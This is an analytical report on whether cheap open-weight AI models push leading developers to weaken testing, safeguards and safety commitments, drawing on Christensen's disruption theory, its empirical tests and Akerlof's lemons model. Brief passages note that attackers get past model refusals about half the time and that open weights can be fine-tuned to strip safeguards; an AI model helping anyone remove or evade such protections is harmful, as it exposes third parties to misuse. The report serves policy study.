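# Whether cheaper AI entrants erode the safety standards of the leading developers

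## The question and the terms it needs

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, build protections into and around them, and publish policies on when they would hold a model back. Much of this began as voluntary promises. The work takes money and time, and it annoys some customers, because a filter that blocks questions about making poisons also blocks some questions from chemistry teachers. Meanwhile, cheaper models, many of them Chinese and free to download, have won a growing share of use. The question is whether the leaders' practices and promises can last under that kind of competition. This is partly a question about AI and partly an old question about what happens to an established firm's standards when a cheaper competitor enters its market.

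The American telecommunications company AT&T illustrates the choice buyers face. Its systems process about 45 billion tokens a day (a token is the unit of text by which AI companies bill, roughly a word or part of one). In *The Tokenomics Equation*, Markus (2026), the company's chief data and AI officer, reported that only a small percentage of its tasks need the most sophisticated models. AT&T therefore built a gateway, software that picks a model for each request based on speed, cost and expected quality. Markus reported savings of up to 90%. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026), which relays an interview in The Information, gives a smaller saving of up to 56% on coding and some other advanced tasks, with a 2% loss of quality. The smaller figure is probably more informative because it covers harder work and is reported alongside the loss of quality.

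Cheaper entrants appeal to customers because their list prices are much lower. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work. For V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the vendor Yotta Labs (2026) quotes $0.60, or $1.20 at peak hours. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's price advantage, because Anthropic recommends a different model, Opus 5.5, for most everyday work. But the savings can decide whether a business is viable. At Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, model costs had cut the gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, as Constantin reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (2026).

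Switching models also takes work. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a running system in the past year. Of those, 70% reported a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% reported almost none. Kulp (2026) found in August, in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies. An incumbent therefore has some leeway before its customers leave, though less each time a buyer installs a gateway like AT&T's.

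### Leaders, entrants and open weights

The leading developers, or incumbents, are the companies with the strongest models and the oldest published safety policies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An entrant is a newer supplier that wins customers from the incumbents. Unless noted otherwise, its product is cheaper and somewhat weaker. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are the usual examples, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* adds the much larger Chinese firms Tencent and Xiaomi.

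Two terms come from the business scholar Clayton Christensen. In low-end disruption, an entrant first takes the least demanding customers with a cheaper, adequate product and then moves up the market. The entrant gets its opening from overshoot, the point at which a product improves beyond what most customers need or will pay for. AT&T has something close to a working rule for finding overshoot. In Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*, AT&T vice president Mark Austin said that open models run six to ten months behind the best closed ones. An open model should therefore be able to do any task that a closed model has handled for more than a year, perhaps after some rewording of the instructions. AT&T reviewed its roughly 150 AI uses on that basis and found that such tasks made up about 25% of its tokens.

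In this report, "open" means open-weight. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls and answers requests from there. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on governing open-weight models, stresses that a release cannot be contained afterwards, and that other people can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) to get round the safeguards its maker built in.

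Open-weight models can be American, and they can come from leading developers. Austin said AT&T had "mostly focused on the American" models, among them Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma. PYMNTS reported that the company was not using DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models and was still weighing their risks, although Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports that Markus was experimenting with Chinese ones. When AT&T moves a task from Claude to Gemma, Anthropic loses the work to Google, another leading developer. A count of "open-weight use" does not distinguish that switch from Harvey's move to Moonshot's Kimi.

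### What a safety standard consists of

"Safety standard" covers at least five activities, and cheap competition need not touch them all in the same way.

In testing before release, the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, tries to get the model to do harmful things, such as breaking into a network or giving real help with a biological weapon, and records how far it gets. An open-weight developer can do this as well as a closed one, and arguably has more reason to, since nobody can withdraw the weights if a problem turns up later.

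Other safeguards are built into the model. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, and some also remove harmful material during training, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. These safeguards are imperfect even on a closed model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. A copy of the weights includes these safeguards, but someone who holds it can also train the refusals away.

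Safeguards around the model are the filters, account checks and monitoring that the developer runs on its own servers. Fable 5.2 has an elaborate set, including filters that screen for queries about cybersecurity and biology and pass many of them to a less capable model. Security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work is disrupted can apply for adjusted treatment. Anthropic also keeps data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It restricts access to its stronger Mythos line, and in September it was offering Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). None of these safeguards come with a downloaded model. AT&T could build its own filters around Gemma, and a careful company would, but a person who wants the model for an attack will not. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*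 reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, and the lack of these safeguards is much of the reason.

Weight security means preventing thieves from copying a model's weights. A stolen closed model is in effect an open-weight model released without warning. The research organisation RAND has a scale for weight security, on which Level 4 means protection against theft by states. A developer that gives its weights away does not need this security and avoids its cost.

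The last part is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. These frameworks consist largely of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law requires the company to make, although some legislation has since drawn on the frameworks. Outsiders have trouble checking whether a company follows its framework, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* also notes.

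On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the best-known collective promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had agreed to. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as China's Zhipu.ai, now Z.ai. Each promised to publish a framework, to state the level at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

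### Three ways for safety to fall

Suppose that safety across the whole market gets worse after cheap entrants arrive. Three different things could have happened.

A composition effect is a fall in average safety caused by users moving to less protected products, without any company changing its practice. A practice effect is a fall in safety caused by a leading developer testing less, protecting its products less or releasing them sooner in response to competition. A commitment effect is a weakening of a company's safety promises, whether or not its current practice changes.

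A little arithmetic shows how easily one passes for another. Let *p* be the fraction of dangerous requests that incumbents' products turn away, *q* the same fraction for entrants' products, and *m* the share of dangerous requests that goes to entrants. Average protection is then

A = (1 − m)p + mq.

If the entrants' share grows by Δm to a new level m′, and the incumbents' rate changes by Δp while *q* stays where it was, the average changes by

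ΔA = Δm(q − p) + (1 − m′)Δp.

The term with Δm is the composition effect and the term with Δp is the practice effect. Suppose, for illustration, that incumbents stop 90% of dangerous requests and entrants stop 50%. If the entrants' share of these requests rises from zero to half, the average falls from 90% to 70%. The average also falls to 70% if the incumbents keep every customer but relax their filters until they stop only 70%. Someone who measures only the average cannot tell these two cases apart, yet they call for different remedies, since in the first the leading developers have done nothing wrong. Promises are not in the formula, but they bear on what *p* will be later.

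Market data can also mislead, because the formula depends on the share of *dangerous* requests, while usage figures count all requests. When AT&T moves call transcripts to a cheaper model, the entrants' or open models' share of tokens rises without putting anyone in more danger. But a handful of people with bad intentions will look for the model with the weakest protection, and they can find it while its market share is tiny, so the danger can grow with little change in the usage figures.

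Measuring the effect on composition requires usage data and safety tests of the products that people move to. Showing an effect on practice requires a record of what the incumbent did over time and some reason to think that competition caused the change. Even that record can be ambiguous. For example, Anthropic has announced an update to its biology filters that substantially reduces false positives, which are harmless queries that the filters block by mistake. The updated filters could be better or just looser, and only a test of how many dangerous queries they still catch would show which.

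Comparing policy texts shows how a developer's commitments have changed, but its conduct can change separately. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, yet Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any protection already in force. Conduct can also weaken while a strict policy stays the same. The same analysis relays Anthropic's complaint that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a new level of dangerous ability, because each level required very costly measures.

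### Cheap entrants and equal rivals

Leading developers also compete with each other, which can produce the same signs of eroding safety standards. A cheap entrant threatens revenue from routine work, while an equally advanced rival threatens the lead itself. An incumbent under price pressure would probably cut back on whatever raises the cost of each request or drives customers away, such as monitoring, data retention and over-eager filters. An incumbent in a race should be more tempted to save time, by cutting weeks of testing or giving up the option of a pause. These responses overlap, but they differ enough that evidence of haste should not automatically count as evidence of price pressure.

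The distinction matters for Anthropic's February revision. According to Williams and Freund, the company mainly argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add protections while other frontier developers did not, and that less responsible actors might then take the lead. This argument is about rivals at the frontier, not the price of routine work, so the revision alone does not show that cheap models erode promises.

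Some companies are hard to classify as either cheap entrants or near-equal rivals. Moonshot belongs to a group of suppliers that Axios describes as cornering the market for cheap intelligence, yet its open-weight Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks when it came out. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Both can be true, because a model can match another on general benchmarks and still trail it in offensive hacking. A supplier can be a cheap entrant for AT&T's call transcripts and a near-equal rival for a programmer's hardest problem, so an incumbent that reacts to it may be reacting to either kind of competition.

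### Four questions for other industries

Airlines, drug makers and chemical companies have also faced cheaper competitors, and their histories are longer than AI's. These industries differ so much that counting the cases where safety fell would reveal little, but asking the same four questions about each makes them comparable.

If buyers can see the hazard, the incumbent can charge more for a safer product and has a reason to keep its standard. AT&T scores models on thousands of benchmark tasks and can state a loss of quality to within a percentage point or so. It has no comparable number for how well a model's refusals hold up against a determined attacker, and developers do not always help buyers assess this. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency.

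An unsafe product can harm its buyers or other people. A plane crash kills passengers who bought tickets. An engineered pathogen could kill people who never used the AI model that helped to make it, so even a perfectly informed buyer of the model may decline to pay for protection against that harm. AI can cause both kinds of harm, and AT&T's caution about Chinese models suggests that buyers do consider risks to themselves.

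A standard that binds only the incumbent raises the incumbent's costs but not the entrant's, so it matters whether the rules cover both. The Seoul commitments show how a gap in coverage can arise unintentionally. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text, the commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, they don't cover a model that trails the best by six to ten months, even if its developer signed them.

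An incumbent facing a cheaper entrant may lower its safety standard to meet the entrant's price, or hold the standard and lose the cheap end of the market. It can also raise the standard and advertise the difference, or press governments to impose it on everybody. Competition can therefore push standards up as well as down. In the same policy that dropped the pause, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose protections prove more effective, provided the cost is comparable.

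## Disruption theory and the tests it has faced

Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption predicts that an established firm facing a cheaper entrant will usually give up the cheap end of its market and concentrate on its better customers. This is profitable at first, but the entrant later competes for those customers too. Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, developed the theory in the 1990s from the history of computer disk-drive makers, and his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* made it famous. If he was right, cheap AI models should shrink the leading developers' share of users well before they lower those developers' safety standards. Later researchers have found that the full pattern is rare, even among Christensen's own examples.

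### From disk drives to steel

In the mid-1970s hard drives typically had disks 14 inches across, and most of them went into mainframes. Manufacturers then brought out 8-inch drives for minicomputers, 5.25-inch drives for desktop machines and 3.5-inch drives for desktops and portables, a sequence that King and Tucci trace in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*. Mainframe owners wanted capacity, so the leading manufacturers worked on increasing it. Christensen calls this a sustaining innovation, meaning one that improves a product in ways existing customers already value, whether by a small step or a breakthrough. Smaller drives held too little for mainframes, but they were light and rugged, and new firms sold them to the builders of smaller computers. Their capacity then grew quickly. In *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, Christensen found that the new firms eventually took the established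 markets too, and that most of the large integrated companies that had founded the industry had to leave it.

Without overshoot, a drive with less capacity could not compete. To find overshoot, Christensen fitted trend lines to demand and supply. He measured demand as the disk capacity that came with the median-priced computer of each class in each year, and supply as the average capacity of that year's new drives in each size. Where the supply line climbs faster, drives of a given size eventually hold more than the typical buyer orders, and smaller drives on a parallel path do so a few years later. However, the method measures the capacity buyers paid for at the going price, which may be less than they could have used.

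Steel is the usual example of entry from below. *Why AI is different and what disruptive innovation theory predicts* (Ojomo, 2025) describes how small mills with electric arc furnaces began making rebar, the rods that reinforce concrete, in the 1960s. Quality and margins were low, and the big integrated steelmakers were happy to leave the business to these minimills. The minimills improved, moved into structural beams, and by the 1990s and 2000s were making sheet steel, one of the big companies' core products.

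The incumbents' managers may have been acting sensibly. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Disruptive Innovation*, a history of the theory, point to how companies choose projects. Interviews with disk-drive managers showed that companies funded proposals with high margins and known customers, even where senior managers had said they wanted to pursue the new markets. A steelmaker that puts its next dollar into sheet steel instead of rebar is making the same choice, which is correct given the figures it has.

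Christensen took longer to explain why entrants also move upmarket. While high-cost incumbents still sell at the bottom of the market, their costs keep the price high enough for several low-cost entrants to undercut them and still earn good profits. Once the incumbents leave, the entrants compete only with each other and the price falls. To recover its margin, an entrant has to improve its product until it can compete with high-cost incumbents again, one tier up, so the pursuit of profit moves both entrants and incumbents upmarket.

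Disruption can take a long time. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) report in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* that the minimill company Nucor took more than 40 years to match the revenue of the largest integrated steelmakers, because the casting technology it relied on improved slowly. Compaq, which made personal computers, took 12 years to match the revenue of the minicomputer maker DEC.

### What counts as disruption

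Christensen complained for years that people used "disruption" for any upheaval in business, and the 2015 article was an attempt to restrict the term. It defines a disruptive entrant as one that starts either at the low end, among customers whom existing products overserve, or in a new market, among people who had been going without. The first personal copiers started in a new market, selling to school librarians and bowling-league operators who could not afford a Xerox machine and had been using carbon paper.

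By this definition, Uber did not disrupt the taxi business, because it began in San Francisco by offering people who already took taxis a service that many thought better. Tesla was not disruptive either, because it began with buyers willing to spend $70,000 or more on a car, whom established carmakers were keen to keep. The definition does not require success, and many internet retailers of the late 1990s followed a disruptive path and went bankrupt. The same innovation can also be disruptive for some firms and sustaining for others. The internet was disruptive for shops but sustaining for mail-order companies, which could use it to make more money in their usual way.

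The distinction matters because incumbents tend to neglect a disruptive entrant but speed up their own development when a newcomer targets their best customers. In the second case, the incumbents usually win. Only 6% of the entrants that took this route in Christensen's disk-drive study succeeded.

A cheap model that sorts AT&T's call transcripts has a low-end foothold, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3, with its near-frontier benchmark scores, competed at least partly head-on with the leading developers. Christensen's theory therefore gives reason to expect those developers to rush, and so shorten their testing, mainly when a rival comes close to the frontier. It predicts that they will largely ignore a rival that is merely cheap.

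### What the theory implies for safety

In Christensen's theory, performance is whatever customers value, so a safeguard counts as performance if buyers want it. If they do not think they need it, an entrant can leave it out and sell for less, just as early minimills could sell steel without the quality that carmakers would have demanded. Regulation prohibits some omissions, however. A discount airline can stop serving meals, but the regulator will not let it skip maintenance.

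When the harm would fall on outsiders, as with an engineered pathogen, this kind of overshoot exists from the start. A programmer who wants the most capable model can still get more safety than they want, and an entrant can exploit that even in a market where the demand for capability would otherwise have kept it out.

The incumbent that retreats to better customers has no reason, on this theory, to lower its own standard. Banks and drug companies may ask for more protection than the customers who left. Suppose, as before, that incumbents start with all the dangerous requests and stop 90% of them, while entrants stop 50%. The incumbents tighten their filters until they stop 95%, but half of the dangerous requests go to the entrants. Average protection becomes

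0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%.

It has fallen by 17.5 percentage points even though no company has weakened its safety standards. This is a composition effect, and the incumbent could publish a truthful and favorable account of its own conduct during the decline.

Moving upmarket, however, gives an entrant some reason to improve safety. To win a hospital's business, it has to meet the hospital's requirements, some of which concern safety. It may also have to take on the incumbent's costs. Christensen and his co-authors saw something similar in American higher education, where newer colleges tried to rise by paying for research, dormitories and athletics like the elite universities, and the ranking hardly changed in decades. If more profitable customers require expensive safeguards, a low-cost AI company loses part of its advantage each time it moves upmarket. But these customers will ask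 for protection against leaks of their own data and errors in their own work, and winning their business gives the company no reason to protect anyone else.

Standards could also fall if incumbents follow Christensen's advice. He recommended that a threatened firm set up a separate unit to build the cheap product, and Christensen and colleagues stress that the unit should be free to adopt its own processes. In an AI company, the parent's processes would include its testing and release rules, so a cheap line run independently of them could have a lower standard under the same brand. That would be a practice effect, and it would not be visible in the flagship model.

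Christensen also says little about what happens when an incumbent can retreat no further upmarket. Disruption takes the incumbent's market share first and its profits later. A firm with no better customers left to move to might cut whatever its remaining buyers do not notice, or it might lobby for rules that bind its competitors, and the theory does not predict which.

Disruption theory leaves out third parties more or less deliberately. Michael Raynor, a Deloitte director who wrote *The Innovator's Solution* with Christensen, explains in *Of waves and ripples* that it makes no difference to the theory whether disruptive or sustaining innovations win, or who introduces them. The theory requires only that markets be efficient enough for consumers' choices to decide what succeeds. Raynor was answering the historian Jill Lepore, who had objected that hospitals, schools and newspapers have obligations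 beyond pleasing customers. He replied that anyone who wants to limit the profit motive so broadly is objecting to free-market capitalism, not to disruption. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that a product can succeed fully by the theory's standards while harming people who never bought it.

### The 77 cases

King and Baatartogtokh carried out the best-known test in 2015, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* They took the 77 examples of disruption in Christensen's first two books on the subject and asked experts on the industries whether the facts fitted the theory. Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* and the introduction to the journal's later debate both put the number of experts at 79, while King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, puts it at 82, so there was about one expert per case.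 Of these experts, 58% were academics, 18% had written book-length histories, 14% came from the industries themselves and 10% were financial analysts.

The survey broke the theory into four elements. For overshoot, the experts judged whether improvement had gone beyond what most customers could absorb. An incumbent counted as able to respond if the expert thought it could have profitably made a simpler, cheaper product and no legal or contractual barrier had prevented it. The last question was whether the leading firms had "floundered", which the interviewers explained as losing significant market share.

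Several of the rules favoured Christensen. When two experts disagreed about a case, the researchers recorded the answer that supported the theory. Losing market share is also much less severe than the collapse of great firms described in the book's subtitle. Christensen and Raynor had picked the cases themselves, presumably because they thought they were good examples. The economist Joshua Gans lists the resulting counts in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, on Digitopoly.

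| Element of the theory | Cases that had it, of 77 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbents were improving along a path of sustaining innovation | 53 | 69% |
| Improvement overshot what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents could have responded but did not | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

Overshoot, the idea that established products improve beyond what mainstream customers want, is plainly the theory's weak element. King mentions airlines and surgery as fields where this had never happened. In other fields, the incumbent had no real chance to respond. A postal service, for example, could hardly have become an email company.

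Multiplying the four shares gives a rough check on whether the elements tend to occur together. If they were unrelated, about 4.4 cases would have all four (77 × 0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62). The experts found 7. We would expect more overlap than that if overshoot let in entrants who then displaced the incumbents, but the comparison is weak evidence because the numbers are small and the cases were chosen as supposed disruptions.

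The survey asked whether products exceeded the needs of *most* customers, a stricter test than the 2015 restatement, which says that incumbents exceed the needs of *some* segments. An industry in which a third of buyers had more than they needed would therefore have counted against the theory in the survey, even though it fits the restatement. Some of the 60 cases without overshoot may be of this kind.

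Gans would have gone further and dropped overshoot altogether. He calls it a sideshow because a firm can serve its current customers exactly as well as they want and still miss the technology that ruins it. He treats the first element as a filter, arguing that the theory never applied to the 24 cases where incumbents were not improving and that a fair test would use the other 53. He would also replace floundering with a stricter condition, that the firm does not recover. Baatartogtokh replied that overshoot is both the evidence and the logic for Christensen's claim that incumbents leave some customers unserved. Baatartogtokh seems to be right about what Christensen wrote, since overshoot is central to both the original model and the restatement. Gans may still have the better theory, but his version is about why good firms fail, while overshoot explains why a buyer would accept a product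 that offers less, including less protection.

The journal also printed objections in Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School counted more than 40 earlier articles that had tested or challenged the theory, whereas King and Baatartogtokh had claimed that scholars had seldom done so. He added that the theory has more than four elements, and that 79 experts are few for 77 industries. The last objection has some force, because with roughly one expert per case, many verdicts must rest on a single person's memory of an industry, and the generous rule for disagreements can rarely have applied. More experts could have changed individual verdicts either way, but they would have had to overturn a great many verdicts on overshoot to make the full pattern common.

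King concludes from the seven matching cases that disruption does happen, but he thinks other explanations fit even those cases better. These include the burden of old commitments in steel, changing economies of scale in meat packing, and the laws of probability in e-commerce. The difference matters for predicting what an incumbent will do. A firm burdened by old commitments faces cost pressure from the beginning and may start cutting costs long before it runs out of better customers.

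### Seagate, U.S. Steel and the quality of the evidence

Lepore, a Harvard historian, had criticized the original cases a year earlier in *The New Yorker*. Slate (2014) called her rereading of Christensen's four industries (disk drives, excavators, department stores and steel) the most substantive and compelling part of her essay. Her best example was Seagate, which Christensen had presented as an incumbent that moved too slowly from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. In a passage quoted in Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*, Lepore pointed out that Seagate's sales doubled to $2.4 billion between 1989 and 1990, and that it was the largest company in the industry in 1997, the year Christensen's book came out. Most of the entrants Christensen had celebrated no longer existed.

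Christensen had addressed part of this in a footnote to his disk-drive history, which first appeared in 1993. Seagate's revenue had stagnated by 1988 as 3.5-inch drives cut into its sales. In 1989 it bought Control Data's disk-drive business, and Christensen agreed with most industry observers that the purchase saved the company. The purchase probably also accounts for much of the doubling. By 1993 two pioneers of the 3.5-inch drive had pushed Seagate into a weak third place in its original market, personal computers, but it had become strong in drives for engineering workstations.

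Both were partly right. Seagate lost ground with its old customers and found better ones, as the theory predicts, but it later led the industry, which readers of the book would not have expected. A firm can survive by retreating upmarket. The hopeful version for safety is that the more careful firm stays in business with a smaller share of the users.

Lepore noted that U.S. Steel was still the country's largest producer. Raynor responded by comparing its revenue with Nucor's. In 1966 U.S. Steel took in $4.4 billion and Nucor $21 million; in 2012 they took in $19.3 billion and $19.4 billion, respectively. Those figures make Nucor's climb hard to deny, but they don't show whether it happened because the big mills retreated rationally, as Christensen thought, or because old commitments crippled them, as King thinks.

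Lepore also attacked Christensen's definition of success in disk drives, which was revenue of $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any single year from 1977 to 1989. Raynor replied that every such cut-off is arbitrary and that she had not shown the findings to depend on this one. He is probably right if the question is who enters a market. The definition is less useful for learning whose products people will be using ten years later, because it counts a firm that passed the mark once and then vanished as a success.

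Christensen's response to Lepore's essay was more emotional than informative. Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen* quotes him calling it "a criminal act of dishonesty". In the interview that Electronic Design describes, he did not discuss disk drives, but he welcomed her help in curbing loose talk of disruption.

King and Tucci had already put the disk-drive industry to a statistical test in 2002. They collected data on practically every maker of hard drives from 1976 to 1995, 174 organisations in all, and asked whether experience in the old formats kept firms out of the next one. In their model the chance that a firm enters the new format in the following year is

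P = e^Z / (1 + e^Z),

where Z is a weighted sum of the firm's characteristics. A firm whose production and sales experience was one standard deviation above average had a Z higher by 0.619, other things equal. That multiplies the odds of entry by e^0.619, or about 1.86. Experience made firms more likely to enter, the opposite of what a theory of blinkered incumbents would suggest.

Entry also seems to have increased sales. Firms that moved into 5.25-inch drives could expect later sales averaging about 87,000 units, compared with an estimated 6,000 had they stayed out. Eight of the ten largest producers in 1995 had started in an earlier format. King and Tucci caution that their estimates leave out the cost of entry and that they could not observe what managers were thinking. A check on the five largest firms found no significant sign that they were slower than the rest, but they may have been,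 since the group is so small.

An incumbent can also innovate late rather than not at all. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, uses data from 1981 to 1998 to separate the possible reasons why disk-drive incumbents innovated later than entrants. Incumbents have reason to delay because new products can undercut their existing ones, but they also want to enter before their rivals. Differences in cost can strengthen either incentive.

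Google, which offers the open-weight Gemma as well as its closed models, looks more like the experienced firms in King and Tucci's study than like the steelmakers that willingly gave up rebar. If the leading AI companies generally compete at the cheap end of the market, the picture of a careful incumbent withdrawing to careful customers does not hold, and one would need to know which safeguards their cheap products have.

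### The iPhone and other predictions

In 2007 Christensen predicted that the iPhone would not succeed. He saw it as a sustaining innovation aimed at the customers of Nokia and other strong incumbents, and under his theory such entrants are unlikely to succeed. According to Lepore, the phone brought in $150 billion in its first five years. Christensen later said that the iPhone was sustaining relative to other phones, but that he should have compared it with the laptop, which it disrupted as a way of getting on the internet.

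The explanation is plausible, but explanations of this kind make a theory hard to refute, because almost any successful product is worse and more convenient than something else. In his answer to Lepore, Raynor listed the iPhone among sustaining entrants that had beaten the odds. A year later he co-wrote the article presenting its growth as the disruption of the laptop. In a note to their 2015 study, King and Baatartogtokh suggest a different reason for the mistake. They say that what consumers wanted from a phone expanded rapidly, and that people who had seemed well served by a Nokia turned out not to be.

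One wrong forecast is weak evidence against a theory that makes probabilistic predictions, as Raynor insists this one does, and some evidence supports the theory. In 2004 Christensen and two co-authors published forecasts for six industries, and four of the forecasts turned out to be right. Raynor's own tests used 48 ventures that Intel had launched. Researchers who did not know the outcomes classified each business plan, and the theory predicted which ventures survived significantly better than chance. In a related experiment, business students got better at picking survivors after some basic instruction in the theory. Raynor puts the gain in accuracy at up to 50%.

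However, only about 10% of the Intel ventures, or roughly five, survived. All the ventures came from one company, and, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, surviving is far from displacing an industry's leaders. These results give some reason to believe that newcomers do better when they avoid competing directly with incumbents, but they have almost no bearing on how incumbents respond or what happens to the quality of incumbents' products.

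The theory also has a mixed record as practical advice. Christensen worked with Kodak on its response to digital photography and praised how the company carried it out. Kodak at one point held 28% of the North American digital camera market but still went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm applied its chemical expertise to other products, such as coatings for flat screens, and prospered. King concludes that an incumbent should first ask whether the contested market is worth winning.

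### Who applies the theory to AI

Gautam Mukunda, whom Christensen mentored, argues in a February 2026 Bloomberg column, republished by Advisor Perspectives, that the frontier AI companies are building the cost structure Christensen warned about. OpenAI spent $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, nearly half its revenue, and projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. A company that sells models only as capable as last year's does not have to pay to develop more capable ones. Mukunda writes that the frontier companies cannot match such a company's price without deepening their losses, and that they would rather pursue the most demanding users anyway.

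Mukunda's evidence for overshoot is weaker. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users protested that they preferred it to the more capable GPT-5. Mukunda counts 800,000 of them, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's users. As he states the theory, customers who need no more improvement must make up most of the market. These users also liked the model for its warmth, and nothing in the column suggests they wanted a cheaper one. AT&T's experience with its own tasks is better evidence, although it comes from a single company.

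Much of the column is about the costs of salaries, data centres and chips that lose their value quickly. That is closer to King's explanation for steel, in which heavy commitments brought the incumbents down, than to overshoot. It is also more worrying for safety, because an AI company that is losing money on routine work and can't easily cut its other bills has a motive to economise on monitoring and testing, even while its best customers remain loyal.

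Ojomo, a researcher at the Christensen Institute, by contrast treats the leaders' products, ChatGPT and Gemini, as the entrants. In his account, organisations first adopt them for narrow tasks that many still regard as experimental. As the tools improve, they move into core work and displace established ways of doing it. The two applications of the theory are compatible because disruption is relative, and OpenAI could be disrupting consultancies while DeepSeek disrupts OpenAI. But they lead to different expectations about safety, since an entrant trying to win over cautious organisations has strong reason to reassure them, while an incumbent facing cheaper rivals is concerned about its margins.

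Mukunda himself raises the main objection. He says Christensen's theory describes continuous, incremental innovation, while artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, would be a sudden leap to which ordinary economics might not apply.

The 2015 restatement allows sustaining innovations to be major breakthroughs, so a leap in capability does not by itself put AI outside the theory. The outcome depends on whether buyers' needs grow as quickly. In disk drives, the capacity of the typical computer grew more slowly than the capacity of the drives. In AI, a model that can do a day's work unaided gives people new uses for it. Mukunda, for example, reports using ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, on tasks that would have been unthinkable then. If most customers are like him, the point at which models exceed their needs keeps moving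 further away, and the leaders keep their market. If most are more like AT&T, whose call-transcript system has roughly stable needs, cheap models will catch up with those needs and continue to meet them.

How quickly entrants catch up also affects safety. When a leading model gains a dangerous new ability, the developer's filters and account checks cover nearly everyone who can use that ability, but only until an entrant's model has it too. Integrated steelmakers lost rebar decades before they lost sheet steel. If AT&T's estimate of the lag is right, an AI developer's safeguards against a particular danger may matter for less than a year, because someone who means harm and is willing to wait can switch to the cheaper model.

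## Economic models of safety under price competition

Economists' models of how competing firms choose quality predict what an incumbent does once it has no better customers to retreat to, which disruption theory does not. The models make different predictions because they assume different things about what buyers can see and what the firms are competing for.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones. An owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon"), but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. Buyers therefore pay the same price for good cars and lemons, and owners of good cars don't sell because that price is too low.

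Suppose that the quality *x* of cars varies evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at a price *p* of up to 2, the only owners who sell are those whose cars are worth less than *p*, and the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p,

which is less than the price, so nobody buys. Cutting the price does not help, because the best of the remaining cars then leave the market too.

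In AI, the hidden quality might be the strength of a model's refusals. A developer that strengthens them pays the whole cost, but if buyers cannot tell, much of the benefit goes to the reputation of AI models in general. Safety that buyers cannot see could therefore decline at every company, which would be a practice effect. The argument does not extend to the whole product. Anthropic can charge far more for Fable 5.2 than DeepSeek does for V4.1 Flash, so buyers evidently can see some differences, mainly in capability.

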